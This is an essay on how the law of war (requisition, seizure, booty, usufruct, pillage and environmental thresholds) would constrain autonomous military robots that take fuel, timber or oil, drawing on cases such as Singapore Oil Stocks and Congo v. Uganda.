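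Article 53 also lets the army seize some private property: equipment for sending news or for transporting people or goods, arms depots and "all kinds of munitions of war". The army must return these items and settle compensation when peace is made. The handbook's examples include motor vehicles, aircraft, barges and telecommunications equipment. It recommends a receipt or, failing that, a record of the nature and quantity of the property and the name of its owner or holder.

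Unlike Article 52, Article 53 does not mention the local commander or prompt payment. Designers might therefore prefer to classify as many takings as possible as seizures, which they could do by reading "munitions of war" broadly. A Völkerrechtsblog post describes the scholarly dispute over that phrase. In 1946 a writer named Smith argued that it covers all movable property that an army can use, including food. Lauterpacht objected that almost all private property would then be open to seizure, which would make the safeguards on requisition pointless. The post prefers a narrower reading, which covers only goods that an army can use directly in hostilities.

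The post also claims that no compensation is due for seized munitions, but Article 53 requires it once peace is made. Seizure differs from requisition in when the owner is compensated, and a farmer in a long war could wait years.

Fuel is a less clear case than grain, since armoured vehicles burn it in battle. But farm diesel has ordinary civilian uses, and the handbook lists fuel among goods for requisition, while its list for seizure covers materials "suitable only" for military equipment and the other listed items. The duty to return seized property also fits fuel badly because burned fuel cannot be returned, though this argument is not conclusive, since armies use up seized ammunition too. The cautious approach is still to seize the farmer's truck under Article 53 if the army needs it, and to requisition the diesel under Article 52.

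*Customary IHL* (2018) quotes the Australian Defence Force's manual, under which seizing private equipment transfers only possession and the items "do not become the property of" the occupying power. The American handbook also requires restoration in occupied territory, but it treats private property validly captured on the battlefield as the property of the capturing state. Under American doctrine, a civilian truck captured in the fighting could become the property of the United States, while an identical truck seized after the occupation began would still belong to its owner. Under both manuals, it is important to log when and where a machine took something, because that record determines whether the army has to return it.

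Even for American forces, the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual takes precedence over the handbook if the two conflict. The department's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced a third update of the manual and highlighted new guidance on identifying lawful targets.

### Municipal property and unknown owners

Article 56 treats the property of municipalities as private. It does the same for the property of institutions dedicated to religion, charity, education, the arts and the sciences, even when the state owns them. An army may take diesel from a national ministry's depot without payment but has to pay for diesel from a town's bus garage or a state university's fuel store.

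Legal title does not always determine whether property is public or private, so the handbook recommends looking at who really benefits from it. A state-owned bank may hold private pensions, and a nominally private company may be under such close government control that armies treat its property as public. If the state and private investors each own part of the property, the occupier should compensate the investors for their share. A company registry could help a machine classify property in easy cases, but cases like these need a lawyer.

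The handbook advises troops to treat property of unknown ownership as public until they find out who owns it. This default is risky for software because the army pays nothing for public property, so a robot could take a fuel drum more freely by doing less to identify its owner. Soldiers who store an unclaimed vehicle can return it when the owner appears, but a robot may burn the fuel within an hour. A designer could let the machine take custody of such property, as the handbook advises, but forbid it to consume any until a person had made reasonable enquiries. If an urgent need made that impossible, the army could record the taking and set aside payment in case an owner came forward.

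### Booty of war and fighting outside occupation

Article 52 provides no authority to requisition during an advance if occupation has not yet begun. Enemy military equipment is the easiest case. The ICRC's *Booty of war* defines booty, in general, as the weapons, vehicles and other goods that an army captures from its enemy during a war. American doctrine allows troops to take any movable property of the enemy state on the battlefield, but private property only if it is necessary and indispensable for the conduct of war, such as weapons or means of transport. The soldier who finds the item acquires no right to it.

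Some equipment remains protected after capture. Prisoners of war keep their helmets, gas masks and other items used for clothing, eating or personal protection. An army that captures a medical vehicle must ensure care for the wounded inside. According to Santerre, an army may not confiscate a recognised relief society's medical supplies, but may requisition them at a fair price for urgent medical needs. A robot that recognised only the enemy's markings on a vehicle would miss these distinctions.

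The handbook also requires an intention to capture the property and a physical act of capture. A robot can perform the act by connecting a hose to an abandoned tank's fuel supply. The intention would have to come from the people who sent the robot, so their orders should specify what kinds of enemy equipment it may capture. Otherwise it would be hard to show that the state had meant to take the fuel.

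Article 23(g) permits seizing other enemy property only when imperatively necessary. The handbook refers to strict necessity, but it also uses the test of a "reasonable connection to the overcoming of enemy forces", which is easier to satisfy. Its examples include seizing vehicles for operations and cutting down trees for troops' firewood. A designer who wants to protect operators from prosecution should use the International Criminal Court's stricter standard, which requires that no other option existed.

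Santerre discussed another test, which justifies taking or destroying enemy public property if a reasonably prudent commander, complying with the law of war, would have authorised it. Santerre noted that the test is slightly circular, because the imagined commander already obeys the law that the test is meant to explain. Engineers cannot get a numerical threshold from the test, but they can make the machine check for alternatives before it requests permission.

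American doctrine applies some of the protections for occupied territory on the battlefield. If private goods have no direct military use, troops may take them only to the extent allowed in occupied territory, and should give receipts and pay when feasible. The handbook does not regard taking food as pillage if residents have fled or there is no time for an ordinary requisition. This exception covers real emergencies, but a robot that routinely let its tank run nearly dry would always be short of time. Its software should therefore start looking for lawful supplies while it still has enough fuel to turn back.

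### Civil wars and the Vicksburg campaign

No treaty provides a requisition procedure for non-international armed conflicts. *Military Foraging* (Aliano and Spivak, 2022), written by two US Navy officers, explains that the recognised government's domestic law governs instead. A government's forces can requisition a farmer's diesel if national law lets them. The constraint layer must then contain that country's rules on who may order a requisition and what the owner is due. If a foreign army is helping the government, the army's lawyers would have to establish whether those powers extend to it. If the lawyers find no such power, the army's machines should use their own supplies or buy from willing sellers.

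The best-known American example of controlled foraging is General Ulysses S. Grant's Civil War campaign against the Confederate fortress of Vicksburg in spring 1863. Grant crossed the Mississippi, left his supply line at Port Gibson on 29 April, and fed his army mainly from the surrounding country. Five days earlier, the Union government had issued the Lieber Code, 157 articles of instructions on the law of war. The code allowed troops to take private property only when military necessity required it for the support of the army, unless the owner had forfeited it through an offence. Officers had to give receipts to owners who had not abandoned their property.

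Grant restricted who could forage. His chief quartermaster, the officer in charge of supplies, oversaw the taking of private property. Special details of trusted men in each regiment collected rations and animal feed, and gave receipts "when there was anyone to take them". An order from his headquarters prohibited pilfering and any unauthorised seizure of private property, on pain of death.

Grant also told his troops to leave each civilian family enough provisions for sixty days. Foragers could check that minimum against a family's larder, but he added that if either soldiers or civilians had to go short, "the citizen must bear it".

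Aliano and Spivak present the campaign as a legal model for modern commanders. It is a good model of organisation because Grant gave the work to named people and set a limit they could understand, with a penalty for breaking it. But his orders show only what he demanded, not how often hungry soldiers complied. His rule for shortages would also be hard to reconcile with Article 55 in a modern occupation, especially if civilians' needs have priority. Grant's foragers could also leave an absent owner without a receipt, whereas a modern army should keep a record for that owner.

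Most of his controls have an equivalent in software. An army can authorise only certain machines to take supplies, limit them to certain goods and have them record everything they take. The sixty-day minimum is harder to encode, since a robot would need data on how many people live in a house and how much they have stored. Searching the house to find out would itself be an intrusion. Punishment cannot deter a robot, so the penalties have to apply to the people who configure and deploy it.

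### Whether a machine can issue a requisition

Article 52 allows requisitions only "on the authority of" the local commander. The commander need not collect the goods in person, and armies have long sent subordinates to do so. A machine could likewise deliver the demand, measure the fuel and issue a receipt. It cannot authorise the requisition, because it is not a commander and the law gives it no powers over the inhabitants. The difficult question is whether a commander can authorise a machine's requisitions in advance or has to decide on each one.

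The wording gives some support to advance authority. The drafters required a written order for levies of money in Article 51, but did not require an individual order for each requisition in Article 52. Grant did not approve every requisition individually either, and although his practice cannot settle the meaning of a later treaty, it shows how armies delegate this kind of authority. Advance authority is also practical, because the units most likely to need local supplies are small, scattered and often out of radio contact, and so would have the most difficulty getting approval for each requisition. Henry Halleck, the Union general whose 1861 rules preceded the Lieber Code, thought that small detachments might have to find food wherever they could, whereas main armies usually had enough.

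Limits set in advance could protect owners better than a soldier's discretion. Software can enforce a daily maximum without the hunger or anger that might lead a soldier to take more. A commander may also think more carefully about one standing order than about the last of many requests in a night, which they might approve after a glance at the screen.

Supporters of case-by-case decisions can point to the words "in the locality occupied". Local officers may know that the harvest failed, that refugees arrived yesterday or that a farm supplies the clinic. Proportionality and civilian need depend on such facts, and an order written last week may not reflect them. If headquarters set the same permissions for every robot in a country, the authority would come from the wrong level of command.

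Grant's delegates were also people, who could notice that a family was starving and leave its corn alone. Aliano and Spivak advise commanders to choose foragers for their experience, judgement and trustworthiness, and to give them a way to get legal advice immediately. Owners can also dispute a price with a human forager or explain that a drum belongs to the school, but they have little chance to do either when a robot arrives at night.

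The treaties do not settle whether a commander can authorise a machine's requisitions in advance. The more convincing reading is that a local commander may do so if the order leaves the machine to decide only whether its conditions are met. For example, the commander might let two named robots take up to 200 litres of diesel a day from three listed fuel merchants for one week, at a fixed price. The commander would first check the merchants' stocks and what local people needed, and could cancel the order if either changed. An order to "requisition fuel as required" would not qualify, because it would leave the robot to judge need and proportion, which the commander must judge.

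Some requests should always go to a person. Food and medical supplies are the clearest cases, because Article 55 requires the army to consider civilian needs, which can change within days. A person should also decide on requests for goods from private homes, property whose owner is unknown and anything the owner objects to handing over. If the robot loses contact, it can continue under an order that is still valid, but it cannot treat silence as approval of a new request. The order would also apply only in the commander's own area, so a robot that crossed into the next district would need authority from the commander there before requisitioning anything.

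## Taking public property and natural resources

A requisition covers goods that someone has already produced, such as diesel in a merchant's tank. But a machine that burns wood could cut it from a state forest, and an army could pump oil from a state field. In occupied territory, Article 55 of the Hague Regulations governs both kinds of extraction. It makes the occupying state only the "administrator and usufructuary" of the enemy state's public buildings, land, forests and agricultural estates, and requires it to safeguard their capital.

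Usufruct is the right to use property and take its yield while preserving its substance. Roman lawyers divided ownership into the rights to use a thing, to take its fruits and to dispose of it. A usufructuary has only the first two. An occupier may therefore put its offices in a ministry building or sell the crop from a state farm, but may not sell the building or the farm. In the Flick case of 1947, a Nuremberg tribunal held that an occupier violates Article 55 whenever it acts as the owner of such property.

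Article 55 does not mention mines, oil, gas or water. *Establishing the Obligations of the Occupier Concerning the Exploitation of Natural Resources* (Nihreieva, 2024) reports that most commentators still apply it to natural resources. A common approach treats resources in the ground as immovable property under Article 55 and extracted ones as movable property, which the army may seize under Article 53 if the state owns them and they have a military use. A robot could therefore take state-owned logs from a roadside stack more freely than it could fell the trees beside it. Felling a tree to make the wood movable would not avoid Article 55, because felling is itself a use of the forest.

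Longobardo (2016) explains in *State Responsibility for International Humanitarian Law Violations by Private Actors* that whether a resource is public or private depends on the domestic law in force before the occupation. If a family or a town owns a forest, the army has to rely on the rules for private property.

### Timber and the rate of growth

The wording of Article 55 comes from the Brussels Declaration of 1874, whose drafters debated how occupiers could use forests. Austria-Hungary's representative pointed out that misuse of farmland did harm for a limited time, while a forest might need many years to recover. The representative proposed either banning occupiers from exploiting forests or limiting the purposes for which they could profit from them. Germany suggested a standard of good and reasonable administration. The delegates kept the general wording and relied on the record of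 their debate to explain it.

Askary and Hosseinnejad (2023), in *A possible legal framework for the exploitation of natural resources*, conclude that the rule distinguished between renewable and non-renewable resources from the beginning. The debate they describe is better evidence for a limit based on the speed of regrowth than for that distinction, since fields and forests are both renewable but recover at different speeds.

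Modern military manuals define such a limit only loosely. The Canadian manual forbids wasteful or negligent use that reduces the property's value. Under the British manual of 2004, an occupier may cut and sell timber as long as the cutting does not exceed "what is necessary or usual". The usual amount is presumably what was cut before the occupation, but "necessary" is harder to interpret, because an army might need far more wood than foresters normally cut. To protect the forest's capital, a designer should limit cutting to the lower of the two amounts.

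Suppose that a state forest grows by 1,000 cubic metres a year and that foresters cut 800 a year before the war. If the local forestry service still cuts 700, the army's soldiers and machines may cut 100 in total. If foresters had been cutting 1,200 before the war, the forest was already shrinking, so the limit should be the annual growth rather than the usual cut. Even within a correct annual limit, a robot could do damage by taking all 100 cubic metres from one stand of old oaks, so the army would need to specify where its machines may cut as well as how much.

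### Oil, minerals and new wells

Oil and minerals do not grow back, so using them consumes part of the substance that a usufructuary must preserve. The drafters of the Hague Regulations borrowed usufruct from national law, but national laws differ on mines. According to Nihreieva, the French Civil Code lets a usufructuary benefit from mines already in operation but gives no right to unopened ones. Spain's code excludes minerals by default, and South African law requires the usufructuary to repay the value of minerals even from existing mines. Chile's code allows the usufructuary to work existing mines without liability for the reduced output.

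Several legal systems also recognise an "imperfect" usufruct over things that can only be used by consuming them, such as money or farm produce. When the usufruct ends, the user returns the same quantity and quality, or the value. An occupier that relied on this rule to pump oil and replace it or pay for it later would face two objections. A usufruct normally rests on the owner's consent, whereas an occupier imposes its use by force, and Article 55 requires the occupier to safeguard the capital rather than replace it.

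Many scholars allow an occupier to keep working existing wells and mines at the pre-occupation rate. Saul, whom Nihreieva quotes, would bar it from increasing production abusively or developing new resources. Azarova, whom Nihreieva also cites, reasons that opening a new mine is a permanent change, which a temporary administrator may not make. Some writers doubt that an occupier may extract non-renewable resources at all. Marja Lehto, who reported on the subject to the UN's International Law Commission, replied that usufruct had traditionally covered such resources.

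Supporters of new wells emphasise the needs of people under a long occupation. Gerhard von Glahn accepted in 1957 that only the legitimate sovereign seemed to have the power to grant concessions, but thought it desirable for an occupier to grant them in the inhabitants' interest. Experts at a 2012 meeting warned that freezing a territory's development would lead to stagnation. Israel's High Court of Justice appeared sympathetic to this argument in a 2011 case on West Bank quarries, when it called for adjusting the law to "the reality of prolonged occupation", though it did not settle the point. According to Longobardo, several scholars strongly criticised the court's reasoning. Nihreieva concludes that economic realities may justify using newly found resources if outside supervision prevents abuse.

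In a July 2024 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states and gives legal advice to UN bodies, found Israel's use of natural resources in the occupied Palestinian territory inconsistent with its legal obligations. It criticised Israel for granting mining concessions in part of the West Bank exclusively to Israeli-operated quarries. It did not rule on whether an occupier may open new quarries, which remains disputed. Reserving concessions for the occupier's own companies would be just as hard to defend in the Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine, which hold a large share of the country's key natural resources.

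The argument for allowing new wells in occupied territory depends on benefits to the local population, so it barely applies to an army that wants to fuel its own machines. A constraint layer can therefore block the use of any well or mine that was not operating when the occupation began. Limiting production to the previous rate is harder, because fighting may have stopped production or destroyed the records.

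### The Singapore Oil Stocks case

Using only existing wells does not make extraction lawful, as the 1956 judgment in the Singapore Oil Stocks case shows. ICRC's *Singapore, Bataafsche Petroleum v. The War Damage Commission* reproduces most of the reasoning. Three Dutch companies had been producing and refining oil in Sumatra, in the Netherlands East Indies, and had 32 underground reservoirs in production by the end of 1941. The colonial government damaged the installations to keep them from the Japanese. After the invasion, a Japanese technical unit under military discipline repaired them within a year and resumed pumping from the existing reservoirs, without opening any new fields.

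The Japanese forces shipped much of the oil to Singapore and distributed it from there to military and civilian users. When British troops landed in September 1945, they seized the remaining stocks as booty of war. The companies claimed compensation. An army can take only the enemy state's property as booty, so the case depended on whether Japan had ever owned the oil.

Chief Justice Whyatt held that it had not, for several independent reasons. He first found that the Japanese had seized the oilfields under a plan to supply Japan's naval, military and civilian needs at home and abroad, not just those of an occupying army. He called this plunder, which could not transfer title.

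He then considered whether Japan could have seized the crude oil as "munitions of war" under Article 53. The British military manual defined these as things "susceptible of direct military use". Crude oil in the ground did not qualify, because the army needed elaborate installations and civilian technicians to extract, transport and refine it before use. It was also immovable, whereas that part of Article 53 covers movable goods.

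The Japanese had not given the owners a receipt either. Article 53 does not expressly require one, but Whyatt followed Dutch courts that had held seizures of a car and two motorcycles invalid because the Germans had given no acknowledgement. Everyone knew that the Japanese had seized the oilfields, but the companies could not find out how much oil had been taken, so they could not claim the compensation due under Article 53. Japan had appointed a custodian to represent absent owners, and the army could easily have given the custodian its production records.

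Whyatt added that even after a valid seizure, the army would have had to hold any unused oil for its owners once the fighting ended. The British side objected that this made no sense for fuel, which is hard to trace to an owner. Whyatt replied that the owner was known in this case. The companies had kept their title throughout, and the appeal succeeded.

One of the ICRC's discussion questions is whether the court, in finding plunder, confused the rules on starting a war with the rules on conduct during it. The objection has some force, because the companies' argument relied partly on Japan's reasons for invading. But the findings on crude oil and receipts do not depend on those reasons. The decision also came from one national court and concerned privately owned oil. The court classified crude in the ground as immovable property, which suggests that state-owned crude in the ground falls under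 Article 55's rule of usufruct.

The case also complicates the rule on booty. A robot that refuels from a captured enemy depot may be taking fuel that the enemy stole from a civilian company. The capturing army should record any sign of an earlier owner, such as a company's name on the tanks, and how much fuel its machines used.

### Whose needs the yield may serve

Whyatt distinguished Japan's general war effort from the needs of an army of occupation, and other Nuremberg-era judgments made a similar distinction. The International Military Tribunal held that an occupier may charge the local economy only for the expenses of the occupation, and only as much as that economy can reasonably bear. Under the Krupp judgment, an occupier must not use requisitioned goods or the territory's economic assets to support a war against the inhabitants' own country.

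Scholars disagree about how far the occupying army may supply itself. Longobardo thinks an occupier may use the territory's natural resources to sustain its occupation, provided it does not deplete them. Nihreieva ties the amount more closely to the local population's needs, though she accepts that the occupier may meet its security needs and cover administrative costs. She quotes Daniëlla Dam-de Jong, a scholar of natural resources in wartime, who rules out using the proceeds to pay for military operations.

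As with requisitioned fuel, a robot guarding a waterworks in the occupied district could probably burn a modest amount of state timber, but one searching for targets at the front could not. A patrol that protects both residents and the army's supply route is harder to classify, and a lawyer would have to do so before the mission.

Taking resources may be unlawful even if the occupier promises to benefit the population. In 2003, Britain and the United States told the UN Security Council that they would protect Iraq's oil and use it for the benefit of the Iraqi people. Some experts thought even this would amount to pillage. Nihreieva notes that no explicit rule requires an occupier to consult the inhabitants, but recommends involving their representatives in decisions.

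### Congo v. Uganda

The ICJ considered such a claim of local benefit after Ugandan troops fought in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 1998 and 2003. In *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the court found no credible evidence that the Ugandan government had a policy of exploiting Congo's resources or had intervened to obtain them. It did find ample evidence that Ugandan officers and soldiers, including the most senior officers, had taken part in looting, plundering and exploiting those resources, and that the military authorities had done nothing to stop them.

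Some of the most damaging evidence came from Uganda's own inquiry, led by Justice David Porter. It found that soldiers had taxed gold and that General James Kazini, who commanded the Ugandan forces in Congo, had told his officers not to interfere with a company that smuggled diamonds. Uganda's president had broadcast an order in December 1998 against soldiers trading in Congo. Kazini then sent his own radio messages, but the inquiry concluded that he meant them "to cover himself", and there was little or no follow-up.

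The ICJ held Uganda responsible for its soldiers' conduct even if they had disobeyed orders or exceeded their authority. Longobardo explains that the rule for armed forces is stricter than the usual one for state officials because it also covers soldiers' private acts. Uganda had also violated a duty of vigilance by failing to take adequate measures to stop its forces from looting. The ban on pillage applied wherever its troops were present, whether or not they occupied the area.

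Because Uganda was the occupying power in Ituri, a district in the north-east, it also had to take appropriate measures to prevent private people and companies from plundering there. Outside Ituri, the ICJ did not hold Uganda responsible for failing to stop looting by rebel groups, since Uganda did not control them. Uganda argued that any exploitation had benefited the local population, but the judges found no reliable evidence for this.

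The judgment did not discuss autonomous machines, but its reasoning would make it difficult for a state to blame a robot for violating its settings, because the armed forces choose the settings and deploy the robot. Issuing the right software restrictions would resemble the president's broadcast if nobody checked that units installed them and the machines obeyed them. In occupied territory, the army would also have to monitor what private contractors' machines took.

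The ICJ rejected one of Congo's claims, that Uganda had violated its sovereignty over its natural resources, a principle that gives states and peoples control of the resources in their territory. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005), the judges recognised the principle's importance but did not think it applied to looting by members of an intervening army. Longobardo disagrees, arguing that the principle grew out of the right of peoples to self-determination, which continues during an occupation, and that the UN Security Council has referred to it in resolutions on occupied Iraq. The disagreement made little difference to Uganda's liability, because the looting was already pillage. It could matter more if an occupier extracted resources in an orderly way and claimed that usufruct allowed it.

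Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not agree on compensation, so the International Court of Justice set the amount in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022). It ordered Uganda to pay $325 million, including $60 million for natural resources. Payment was due in five annual instalments of $65 million, the last on 1 September 2026. The $60 million was a global sum, an overall estimate rather than a total of itemised losses. Machines that measured and recorded each taking would give a court better evidence than it had in this case.

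### Pillage and sustainable use in the 2022 principles

The International Law Commission completed 27 principles on the environment and armed conflict in 2022. The UN General Assembly took note of them, encouraged states to circulate them, and annexed them to its resolution *Protection of the environment in relation to armed conflicts* (2022). The principles are not a treaty, but some restate binding law, and the resolution describes the rest as recommendations for developing it.

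Principle 16 reads, "Pillage of natural resources is prohibited." According to Askary and Hosseinnejad's summary of the Commission's commentary, the prohibition applies in international and non-international armed conflicts. The commentary adds no new definition of pillage, so the dispute about private use applies to timber and oil as much as to trucks and furniture.

Under Principle 20, to the extent that an occupier is permitted to use natural resources for the benefit of the protected population and for other lawful purposes under the law of war, it must ensure "their sustainable use" and minimise harm to the environment. The commentary presents sustainable use as the modern equivalent of usufruct. Occupiers should be cautious with non-renewable resources and keep production no higher than before the occupation, and they must use renewable resources in a way that preserves their capacity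 to regenerate.

The Netherlands and Jamaica welcomed this principle as an updated reading of usufruct. The United States did not oppose it but wanted to replace "shall" with "should", because it did not think the principle reflected an existing obligation. Lehto refused, arguing that usufruct and sustainable use both exist to prevent overexploitation, and that interpreting an old rule in light of later law does not turn it into a recommendation.

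Her argument is convincing for the core of the principle, since an occupier that strips a forest violates Article 55 whatever the rule is called. It is less convincing for the general duty to minimise environmental harm, which Article 55 does not contain. An American rule set might therefore treat parts of Principle 20 as policy where a Dutch one treated them as law. Both would still need to limit how much wood a robot cuts, based on regrowth.

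Principle 19 also requires an occupier to respect the territory's environmental laws and to change them only within the limits of the law of war. Local rules may protect certain species or ban cutting down trees in the nesting season, and a machine would need those rules in its data too.

### Territory held by armed groups

Article 55 gives rights only to an occupying state. The treaties on non-international armed conflict contain nothing similar for armed groups, although many armed groups govern territory. Askary and Hosseinnejad cite ICRC estimates from 2022 that at least 175 million people lived in areas controlled by armed groups, and that 77 groups had full and exclusive control of territory. If every use of a natural resource by such a group were illegal, the group could not lawfully supply residents with water or firewood.

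Dam-de Jong (2013) points out in *International law and governance of natural resources in conflict and post-conflict situations* that the law of war mainly regulates violence, while exploiting resources is a way to sustain a war rather than an act of war. In later work, she argued for an exception to the view that all exploitation by armed groups is illegal. Under this exception, which could extend to oil, a highly organised group with effective control of territory could exploit resources on a small scale to fund its civilian administration and meet the population's basic needs. She relied partly on an ICJ opinion on Namibia, which held that the inhabitants' welfare matters in deciding whether to recognise an illegal regime's acts. She also drew an analogy with occupation, where daily life has to continue even though the authority in control has no legal title.

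Askary and Hosseinnejad accept the humanitarian argument but propose a narrower permission. An armed group could administer renewable resources for residents, without the right to profit from them, and could not use oil or minerals. They cite armed groups' record of abusing diamonds and oil, and the Security Council's position that warring parties should not use natural resources to prolong a conflict. They concede that even this permission lacks a firm basis in existing law, and offer it as a proposal for future law.

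The European Union made an exception of this kind in 2013, when it permitted sales of oil and gas equipment to areas held by the Syrian opposition to help civilians there. The decision shows that governments may tolerate an armed group exploiting resources for civilian purposes, but a sanctions exemption does not establish a general right to do so. Dam-de Jong's proposal better reflects the cost of running a town, but the narrower one would be easier to police, since oil revenue can pay for weapons as well as schools.

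Neither proposal would let a group fuel its military machines from the resources it controls. National law determines whether a government fighting the group may use state forests and oilfields, as it does for requisitions.

### What a machine would need to know

Before it cut a tree or pumped oil, a machine would need four facts:

| Fact | For a tree | For oil |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Whether the state, a town or a private person owned the forest under the law before the occupation | Whether the state or a company owned the oil before anyone seized it |
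| Status of the territory | Whether the machine's own state occupies the area | The same |
| Rate of renewal | Annual growth, the usual cut, and everything already cut that year | No renewal; whether the well was already working, and its earlier output |
| Beneficiary | Whether the wood serves residents, the occupation or fighting elsewhere | The same |

Maps and registers can identify the owner in simple cases. Sensors can help measure quantities, for example by measuring a trunk to estimate its volume or metering the flow from a well. Growth rates and past production have to come from forestry plans and operators' records. If those are missing, a person should set a low provisional limit for timber and block oil extraction until someone has established the earlier production rate.

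Whether territory is occupied is a legal judgment that the machine should receive from its headquarters. In the Congo case, the ICJ required evidence that Ugandan forces had replaced the Congolese government's authority with their own. It found this in Ituri but not at Kisangani Airport, even though Uganda admitted to having "administrative control" there. Judge Pieter Kooijmans thought the test too narrow, because Uganda's invasion had removed the government's authority over a much wider area. Since judges disagreed about this years later, a machine cannot decide it from the number of friendly troops nearby.

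An army that holds an airfield but does not occupy the surrounding area cannot rely on usufruct to cut timber in the state forest there. Outside occupied territory, its soldiers may cut the enemy state's trees only under the necessity test in Article 23(g). A robot allowed to cut timber in an occupied district should therefore not apply that permission on the battlefield.

The beneficiary can change after a lawful taking. For example, a robot might load state timber for a local patrol, and a commander might send it to the front an hour later. The system would therefore have to repeat this check whenever its mission changed, and unload the timber if the new mission did not qualify.

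## Applying environmental and civilian survival limits

The law of war has rules that protect the natural environment and the things civilians need to survive, whoever owns the resource. An army can break these rules by taking too much of a resource it is otherwise entitled to use, for example under a valid requisition for a farmer's grain or a right of usufruct over a state forest.

The ICRC's *Guidelines on the Protection of the Natural Environment in Armed Conflict* (2020) restate these rules with a commentary. They define the natural environment to include drinking water, farmland, food and livestock as well as wild plants, soil and air. The water in a village well is therefore part of the environment, but the pump is not. The Guidelines are the ICRC's own reading of the law, not an agreement among states. *The protection of the natural environment under international humanitarian law*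 (Obregón Gieseken and Murphy, 2023) explains that outside experts reviewed the text in a personal capacity, but the ICRC did not consult governments.

### Widespread, long-term and severe damage

Outcry over herbicide use in the Vietnam War led to two treaties, according to a UN review reproduced in the ICRC's *Protecting the Environment during Armed Conflict*. The 1976 Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) forbids its members to harm one another by deliberately manipulating natural processes, for example by seeding clouds to cause rain. Additional Protocol I followed in 1977. Under its Article 35(3), an army may not use a method or means of warfare if it intends or can expect the result to be "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the environment. Article 55 requires care to protect the environment against such damage, and bans methods or means that would harm the population's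 health or survival by causing such damage.

The two treaties use almost the same words, but with different meanings:

| | ENMOD | Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Any one is enough | All three must be present |
| Area ("widespread") | Several hundred square kilometres | Not defined; the ICRC suggests the same area |
| Duration ("long-lasting" or "long-term") | Months, or about a season | Not defined; the ICRC suggests years, possibly 10 to 30 |
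| Severity ("severe") | Serious or significant harm to, or disruption of, people's lives, resources (natural or economic) or other assets | Not defined; the ICRC suggests large-scale disruption of an ecosystem or harm to people's health or survival |

ENMOD's negotiators said their definitions applied only to that convention. Several delegations negotiating the Protocol agreed that its terms had different meanings, but did not explain how they differed. The UN Environment Programme has recommended using ENMOD's definitions as a starting point. The ICRC does so for area but not for duration, because the Protocol's drafters were thinking of damage to whole ecosystems that would last longer than a season. The ICRC's approach is a reasonable compromise, but no court has to accept its numbers.

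The Protocol's threshold is very high, and a few robots cutting firewood would fall far below it. During the negotiations, one delegation cited the spraying of about 25,000 square kilometres of South Vietnam. The British military manual concludes that the burning of Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, which left soot on roughly 8,000 square kilometres, would probably have met the tests for area and severity. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded, on limited information, that the damage had not reached the threshold, even though pollution at some sites threatened human health. After the war of 1998 to 2000 between Eritrea and Ethiopia, a claims commission found that the loss of trees, seedlings, terraces, and gum and resin plants fell well below the threshold. Murphy and Obregón report in *Fighting without a Planet B* that some people consider it almost unattainable.

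Diverting water can do much wider damage. In southern Iraq, drainage works and dams devastated the marshlands, turned land to desert and drove some species extinct. The ICRC cites this as evidence that the parts of an ecosystem depend on one another, but does not say that the damage met the Protocol's threshold. The commentary also accepts that damage to many small areas can add up to widespread damage. The army should therefore estimate the combined damage from a whole fleet of machines.

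Military necessity cannot justify damage above the threshold, so a constraint layer should enforce the threshold as a limit with no override. But this limit would rarely stop a machine. Software that checked only this limit could let robots empty every well in a small district, as long as the groundwater recovered within a few months.

### Customary rules and the states that contest them

Three rules in the ICRC's study of customary law deal with the environment:

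- **Rule 43** forbids attacking any part of the environment that is not a military objective, and forbids attacks that would do excessive incidental damage to it. It also prohibits destroying any part of the environment unless imperative military necessity requires it.
- **Rule 44** requires armies to use methods and means of warfare with "due regard" for the environment and to take all feasible precautions against incidental damage. Scientific uncertainty about the effects does not excuse an army from taking them.
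- **Rule 45** repeats the ban on widespread, long-term and severe damage and forbids using the destruction of the environment as a weapon.

The ICRC considers all three rules binding in international armed conflicts, but says only that Rules 44 and 45 "arguably" apply in civil wars.

The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I and appears to be a persistent objector to the damage threshold in Rule 45. A persistent objector is a state that has opposed a customary rule since the rule began to form and is therefore not bound by it. Israel reportedly does not regard Articles 35(3) and 55 of the Protocol as customary law either. Some critics argue that no such custom could form over the objections of "specially affected" states, but lawyers disagree about which states those are.

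The United Kingdom and France have joined the Protocol. Their objection to Rule 45 concerns nuclear weapons, so it does not affect a robot looking for fuel. A British rule set must therefore include the ceiling as law, while an American one might include it as policy. The US Army's 2015 *Operational Law Handbook* described the rule as an "absolute ceiling of permissible destruction", but a later edition states that the handbook does not represent official American policy on which rules are binding.

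States also disagree about whether the law protects parts of nature that nobody uses. The ICRC treats every part of the environment as a civilian object unless it becomes a military objective. Under the rival, human-centred view, a part of nature is protected only if civilians rely on it or would suffer from damage to it, so a bush in an uninhabited desert has no protection under the general rules. In the 1970s, British delegates similarly said that environmental protection should be considered in the context of civilians' health and survival. Israel has also linked environmental protection to civilians' health and well-being, and the United States has questioned whether environmental considerations are always relevant to proportionality.

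The human-centred view fits some ordinary military practices, such as firing a shell at empty ground to calibrate a gun. The ICRC tolerates these as a limited exception. It bases its own view partly on Article 35(3), which protects the environment without mentioning people. Obregón Gieseken and Murphy add that, given current science, it is unsound to claim that environmental damage will often have no foreseeable effect on civilians. Their point is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that nature deserves protection for its own sake, because if most damage eventually harms people, the human-centred view would also forbid much of it.

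The disagreement doesn't affect the protection of a village well, because people drink from it. It could matter for a remote spring that only wildlife uses, because an American lawyer might find no general environmental rule against draining it.

### Which rules apply to extraction

Software for controlling attacks often includes a proportionality check, which weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage. This check is poorly suited to decisions about taking water and timber. The rule of proportionality applies to attacks, which Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary", and pumping a well is usually not an attack. The check could also appear to justify taking all of a village's water if the mission were important enough.

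International criminal law has a similar gap. The Rome Statute's war crime of excessive environmental damage requires someone to have intentionally launched an attack, so prosecutors would have to charge harmful extraction as another crime, such as pillage.

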